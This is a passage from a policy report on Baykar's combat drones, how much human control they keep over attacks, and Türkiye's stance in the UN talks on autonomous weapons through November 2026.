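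Baykar delivered the first three Kızılelmas to the Turkish security forces in November 2026, after 600 sorties in the programme, according to Haber's *Türkiye havacılık tarihinde yeni dönem! KIZILELMA'dan tarihi başarı* (2026). Baykar says no uncrewed fighter jet had entered service before. In early December, Δημητράτος (2026) reported in *Kizilelma*, for the Greek site OnAlert, that Selçuk Bayraktar wants to build 100 Kızılelmas a year. Baykar currently builds 250 TB2s and 60 Akıncıs a year, and it plans to add between 10,000 and 50,000 small kamikaze drones.

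In its announcement of the formation flight, Baykar wrote that fleets of Kızılelmas will perform "patrol and interception missions" autonomously. Intercepting an aircraft can mean escorting it home or firing a missile at it, and Baykar did not say whether the Kızılelmas would fire autonomously.

### What the Bayraktar brothers have said about human control

The clearest statement came in April 2023, when Selçuk Bayraktar, who led the Kızılelma's design, described the aircraft as "highly autonomous, under human purview of course", according to Al Jazeera's *Turkey’s Baykar to build new ‘highly autonomous’ combat drone*. "Purview" could mean that a person approves each shot, or only that a person watches. The American company Anduril has been more specific about its own uncrewed fighter. Daily Sabah quotes one of its vice-presidents telling reporters that the aircraft flies its mission "under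 the watchful eye of an operator 'on the loop'".

In August 2023 Selçuk told Daily Sabah (2023) that Baykar was working on artificial intelligence to make flight safer and to let aircraft perceive their surroundings.

His brother Haluk, the chief executive, has gone further. In the Atlantic Council's *Q&A with Haluk Bayraktar*, he says he expects the Kızılelma to operate "on its own with a fleet control system" and that Baykar does not see it mainly as a companion to crewed jets. A small number of operators would fly it, with artificial intelligence to "assist with delegation of command", though he doesn't say which commands. In Ukrinform's *Haluk Bayraktar, CEO of Baykar* (October 2025), he predicted that the world would move from individual aircraft to intelligent swarms within ten years, and that "thinking machines" could be teammates within twenty.

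Selçuk made the boldest forecast in July 2026, when he told a group of NATO parliamentarians that uncrewed aircraft will replace all of the world's roughly 15,000 fighters, probably within 30 years. Anadolu Agency's *Baykar Yönetim Kurulu Başkanı Selçuk Bayraktar, NATO parlamenterlerine KIZILELMA'yı anlattı* reported the speech. Even replacing the fighters one for one would take 500 new aircraft a year, five times Baykar's target for the Kızılelma. The forecast is about removing pilots from the aircraft, and people could still approve every shot an uncrewed fighter takes.

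### Jamming, speed and too few operators

Baykar's announcements emphasise GPS jamming, and Al-Monitor (2026) gives it as a reason for the new munitions. But GPS jamming only deprives the aircraft of its position, which terrain matching restores without changing the operator's role. Jamming the data link cuts the operator off from the weapon, and better navigation doesn't restore that connection. An armed force that expects to lose the link can limit its drones to fixed coordinates, which works for a bridge or a fuel depot. To hit a missile launcher that moves every hour, it needs software that can recognise the launcher.

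Speed is a weaker reason to automate the decision to attack than people often assume, at least for Baykar's current aircraft. The K2's top speed is about 200 kilometres an hour. For the Kızılelma, a signal's round trip through a geostationary satellite takes roughly half a second, not counting the operator's reaction time. That delay is tolerable when firing a missile at a target dozens of kilometres away, as the Kızılelma has done. It would be a serious handicap in a close dogfight, and Haluk Bayraktar does advertise "aggressive maneuvering".

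The shortage of operators is probably the strongest pressure to let the aircraft decide when to attack. A TB2 needs a crew of about three. Haluk Bayraktar expects three to five uncrewed aircraft to replace each crewed fighter, and Baykar wants to make small kamikaze drones by the tens of thousands. In the attack plan that Army Recognition describes, large numbers of Sivrisineks go in first to make the enemy switch on radars and use up missiles, Mızraks hit the air defences that survive, and K2s follow against the most valuable targets. One crew could assign fixed targets to all these aircraft before launch, but could not examine dozens of moving targets in the few minutes when the weapons arrive.

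Militaries also have reason to keep the decision to attack with humans. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee who had spoken to several branches of the Ukrainian military says those branches could field drones that find and strike targets alone, but don't allow it because the software still makes too many mistakes. Ukraine has as much jamming as any battlefield and a severe shortage of soldiers, so this is good evidence that these pressures alone don't lead a military to hand the decision to software.

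### Two readings of Baykar's record

People who want new rules on autonomous weapons worry more about gradual change than about a sudden switch to killer robots. In *Loitering munitions*, Bode and Watts (2023) concede that these munitions do not appear to be in use as autonomous weapons, but they are concerned about the "latent capability" built into some of them. Tired or frightened operators may trust the software's suggestions too readily, or lack the information to question them. A side that is losing may also turn the latent capability on.

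Exports strengthen this argument. Baykar has sold the TB2 to 36 countries and the Akıncı to 16, and Janes' *SAHA 2026* (2026) reports an agreement to deliver 12 Kızılelmas to Indonesia from 2028. Quwa sees Baykar's existing customers as a ready market for the new munitions, which a TB2 may be able to direct. A country that bought a remotely piloted drone in 2021 could therefore pair it with weapons that are much more autonomous, without building a new force.

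Sceptics answer that none of this makes the TB2 an autonomous weapon. People fired its weapons in all four of its best-known wars, so its record is evidence about cheap air power. Federico Borsari, a drone warfare expert, makes a broader claim in Rudaw's *AI still not making kill decisions in drone warfare*. He says that, on the available evidence, artificial intelligence supports the people who choose targets and does not replace them, and that the human remains "in or on the loop". But a weapon with a human on the loop is already autonomous, so his description includes some autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian test that New Scientist reported also contradicts him.

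The sceptics are right about the TB2, and some of their opponents agree. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty, distinguishes autonomous weapons from drones "where a human operator remotely decides to take a life". Its *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) lists five known makers of autonomous weapons, including STM but not Baykar.

But that list dates from August 2024, before Baykar had shown the K2, the Mızrak or the Sivrisinek. Since then the company has added target recognition to the TB2 and advertised munitions with automatic target detection, which is the step-by-step pattern Bode and Watts describe. Baykar has not shown that attacks no longer need a person's approval. In *What Kind of Weapon System Is the Baykar Kemankes?*, Kasapoglu expected the same progression for an earlier Baykar munition, the Kemankes small cruise missile.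 He wrote that the first versions would not select targets without a human, but that the missile's autonomy would be very different by the 2030s and 2040s.

Baykar could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing whether an operator has to mark an object before the K2's camera locks on, and what the K2 does if the link fails while it is still searching. If it waits for an operator and otherwise flies home or ditches, the Future of Life Institute is still right to leave Baykar off its list. If it can pick an object and dive without an operator's input, Baykar makes autonomous weapons, even if a crew is watching through a TB2's camera.

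## Which rules on autonomous weapons does Türkiye accept?

Türkiye accepts that the existing law of armed conflict covers autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 it joined a consensus on a non-binding text about them. It opposes a binding treaty and does not accept that a person must directly control a weapon at every stage of its use. A Turkish company could therefore build a drone that picks its own targets without breaking any rule specific to autonomy that Türkiye recognises. Whoever used the drone could still break the general rules on protecting civilians.

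### How the talks in Geneva work

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since May 2014. The treaty is a framework to which states have added protocols containing bans and restrictions, for example on mines and blinding lasers, so a new protocol would be the obvious form for binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group is open to states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups, but it can only make recommendations to the treaty's 128 parties.

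Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, so one country can reject a proposal that every other country supports (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2024). A government that dislikes a text can also let it through and put its own interpretation on record, as Türkiye did in 2026. Human Rights Watch (2024) named India, Israel, Russia and the United States, but not Türkiye, as the main states that had used the consensus rule to stop treaty negotiations.

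In November 2023 the parties asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a preparatory meeting the following week.

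### Friendly and vague, 2014 to 2025

Türkiye's early statements welcomed the talks on autonomous weapons without saying what they should lead to. Speaking for Türkiye in Geneva, Çarıkçı (2014), in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, praised the first four days of informal discussion and asked for another meeting in 2015, but took no position on a treaty. In the same speech, Çarıkçı called mines other than anti-personnel mines legitimate weapons and argued that full use of the existing rules would deal with the humanitarian concerns about them. Twelve years later, Türkiye relied on existing law in much the same way for autonomous weapons.

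Türkiye's *Working Paper* (2024) has one short paragraph on the subject. It calls the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) "the right forum" and describes Türkiye as an advocate of responsible military AI, citing a regional workshop held in Istanbul that May. It does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons.

In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, Türkiye (2025) described autonomous weapons as "a matter of strategic importance". It committed itself to "meaningful human control" in all AI-related developments, including military ones, but did not define the phrase. Campaigners for a treaty use the same phrase, and most of them want to ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control.

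### What Türkiye put on record in September 2026

Türkiye set out its position in detail on 4 September 2026, a few hours before the group adopted its report. The United Nations has published a transcript of the session, but it was made by speech-recognition software and is not an official record.

The Turkish delegate praised the report as a significant achievement and said Türkiye was ready to join the consensus, but then attached a long list of conditions and interpretations. Türkiye said the text must not create new legal obligations or settle the form of any future instrument, and that the word "must" in it only restates duties a state already has. Türkiye has fewer of these duties than most states because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules on protecting civilians. Article 36 of that protocol obliges its parties to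 check whether each new weapon is lawful. The group's report also covers legal reviews, but Türkiye said each state would conduct them according to its own obligations.

Some rules of war bind every state as customary law, whether or not it has signed the relevant treaty. Türkiye also said that accepting the report's wording did not mean acknowledging it as settled customary law. It didn't say which of the rules in question it considers binding.

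Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgment add nothing to existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. This reading is defensible. In the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Italy, which had wanted a more ambitious report, also described the control in it as something people exercise "directly or indirectly".

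Türkiye's interpretation of paragraph 36D is more significant. It reads the paragraph as permitting autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for navigation and self-protection. Navigation is uncontroversial, but self-protection could mean either dodging a missile or firing at the launcher. And because "including" introduces examples, attacking may also be permitted. A commander who authorised a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle in a valley within the next hour would have set mission parameters, but the drone would choose which vehicles to attack.

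The delegate also wanted nothing in the report to affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or to require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data (the examples from which software learns to recognise objects). Companies everywhere guard such material, but outsiders would need some of it, or thorough test results, to find out how often a weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

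Finally, the delegate recalled Türkiye's "consistent position" that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. The record supports this only in part. Türkiye preferred the CCW in 2014, 2024 and 2026, but its earlier statements neither supported nor opposed a treaty. It may have objected in other sessions, and its abstentions in New York from 2023 onwards fit the position the delegate described. In the three documents themselves, however, Türkiye avoided the question.

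Türkiye's statements on human control are less clearly consistent. In 2025 it promised "meaningful human control", but less than a year later it focused mainly on what control does not require. The two statements are compatible if control can be meaningful without being constant, for example when a commander limits the area, the time and the type of target. But if such limits are enough, the 2025 promise allows a weapon that selects individual targets by itself.

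### A definition based on capability

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts had struggled for years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Paragraph 25 of the report gives a "working characterization", which Türkiye accepted as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. The draft in the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) covered a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It also included systems whose target parameters are set by a person and systems used only to destroy objects.

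In den Bosch explained the later version to the group on 4 September, in the session that the United Nations transcribed. The words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so the designers' intent and the weapon's main function make no difference. The group had considered and rejected proposals to define the weapon in those terms. A system with the capability is included when someone uses it.

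The chair also distinguished between personnel choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified, and personnel giving the weapon a category, such as tanks, and letting it determine which objects to attack. Giving a weapon a category does not exclude it from the definition. The distinction implies that a weapon limited to specific groups chosen by personnel is not autonomous in the sense of paragraph 25.

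In den Bosch named no actual weapons, so applying this explanation to Turkish drones is an inference. The Kargu-2 would be an autonomous weapon if its autonomous mode lets the software choose a person or vehicle and dive at it. This would be true even if its operators only ever used the manual mode, because the definition depends on what the drone can do. STM's chief executive said the Kargu-2 cannot attack until an operator presses a button. If that is right, it would fall outside the definition, provided the operator picks the target rather than just starting a search.

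The original TB2 is not an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 because it depends on its crew to pick targets and fire. Baykar could change that with a software update that let the aircraft pick targets and release weapons on its own. The definition would then cover the TB2 even if crews still approved every shot.

This approach avoids the problem that made the Libyan case impossible to settle, since nobody has to know which mode was on during a particular attack. But the capability depends largely on software, which outsiders cannot inspect if states and companies keep the source code secret, as Türkiye insists they may. A government could therefore deny having the capability as easily as it now denies using it.

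The final report is also less helpful to investigators than earlier drafts. Brazil complained at the preparatory meeting that the last version had dropped references to reliability, predictability and traceability that were in every previous one. Traceability means being able to reconstruct what a weapon did and why, which is the information missing for Libya. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for important deletions and last-minute changes, but did not name them.

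The status of the chair's explanation is also somewhat uncertain. Colombia wanted future work to be based on both the explanation and the report. Türkiye began its statement by saying that it was "not going to talk about 25", but then recorded its view that the paragraph leaves later understandings open. Türkiye could therefore argue for a narrower definition in the next round.

### Abstentions in New York

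The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. It decides by majority, so Türkiye cannot block a resolution there, and abstaining has few consequences for it. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one set up informal consultations, but neither started treaty negotiations.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Türkiye |
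|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | abstained |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | abstained |
| November 2025, committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | abstained |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | totals only |
| October 2026 | 163 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The most detailed evidence is the country-by-country record of the committee vote on 6 November 2025 in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). States voted separately on eleven paragraphs before voting on the resolution as a whole. Only Türkiye, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained every time. Five of the paragraphs received no votes against.

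The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December. The UN General Assembly's catalogue entry, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives only the vote totals, so it does not confirm that Türkiye abstained again, although nothing suggests that the country changed its position in under four weeks. For October 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a headline count of supporters but does not show how Türkiye voted.

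Türkiye's preference for the CCW might only partly explain its abstentions. A resolution in New York creates a second forum where Türkiye has no veto, but other governments that prefer the CCW voted yes. Britain, Japan and South Korea all want to keep the work in the CCW, and all three supported the 2025 resolution in committee. So did India, which later told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states must avoid "parallel mandates".

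On the day it abstained in the vote on autonomous weapons, Türkiye co-sponsored a resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain, which the committee adopted by 163 votes to 5. Türkiye accepts general principles for the responsible use of military AI but is much less comfortable with a process aimed at one class of weapon.

### Do the abstainers have something to sell?

Human Rights Watch has a simpler explanation. After the 2023 vote, it listed Türkiye with China, India, Iran and Israel as abstainers or opponents that were "investing heavily" in military AI to develop autonomous weapons. After the 2024 vote, it said the same of "many of these states" without naming them. Human Rights Watch supports a treaty and co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for one.

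Investment does not predict the votes very well. India moved from a no in 2023 to an abstention in 2024 and a yes in the 2025 committee vote, though nobody suggests that it had stopped investing. The abstainers of 2024 included Fiji, which is not a drone power, and several states near Russia, such as Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have more obvious reasons than investment to worry about restrictions on weapons.

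The commercial motive is still plausible for Türkiye, and its own statement is better evidence of it than the list of abstainers. The statement mentions proprietary technology and source code, which a government with no industry to protect would have little reason to do. But this doesn't show that Türkiye wants to keep the option of weapons that choose people as targets, because a company that sells only remotely piloted drones also has source code to protect.

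### For and against a binding treaty

Opponents of a treaty mostly argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Türkiye takes a similar position on the law, but its statement did not claim that these weapons could reduce harm.

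Austria answered that without common rules, states would develop a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Türkiye's statement illustrates the problem. Other states accepted the same paragraphs, but for parties to Additional Protocol I, "must" can refer to duties that Türkiye does not have. Türkiye also declined to confirm that customary law fills the gap. The rules that count as "existing law" therefore differ between states. With a treaty, members would at least know what they had agreed to.

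Supporters also point to dangers that the rules on individual attacks hardly address. The 2024 General Assembly resolution, which Human Rights Watch quotes, mentions an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to "unauthorised recipients and non-State actors". Libya is an example of the last danger, since the Kargu-2 arrived there in breach of an arms embargo. A treaty would not necessarily have prevented this, because the embargo was also binding.

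Both sides cite the pace of technology. India said that rules have to keep up with fast-changing systems and asked for enough time to continue deliberating, without stigmatising the technology or holding up legitimate research. Mexico drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to start negotiating at once. The definition by capability supports Mexico's position, because it doesn't depend on any particular technology. The main open question is how much human control to require, and more study of the technology will not settle that by itself.

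Singapore made the most practical objection. It said that many would regard a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but that a premature one would achieve little if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Türkiye would be one of those states. A treaty without Türkiye could still affect Baykar through its exports. If some of Baykar's customers joined and accepted limits on what they may buy or use, the company would have a commercial reason to offer them weapons that need an operator's approval.

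### The mandate of November 2026

The parties were under considerable pressure to negotiate when their Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of the treaty's parties. As the conference opened, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

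A majority of that size was not enough under consensus rules. On 21 November, the parties agreed to begin developing international rules but left open whether these would be binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up the text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

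There is no readily available record of what Türkiye said at the conference, but it evidently did not block the outcome. The outcome partly suited Türkiye, because the form of the future rules is still undecided. It was also a setback, because Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty, and the parties have now agreed to develop rules that could end up in one.

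In two years Türkiye will again be able to block a binding text on its own. If it did, supporters could take the text to the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it. In its 2025 statement, Türkiye called that treaty "a key instrument" for responsible arms transfers.
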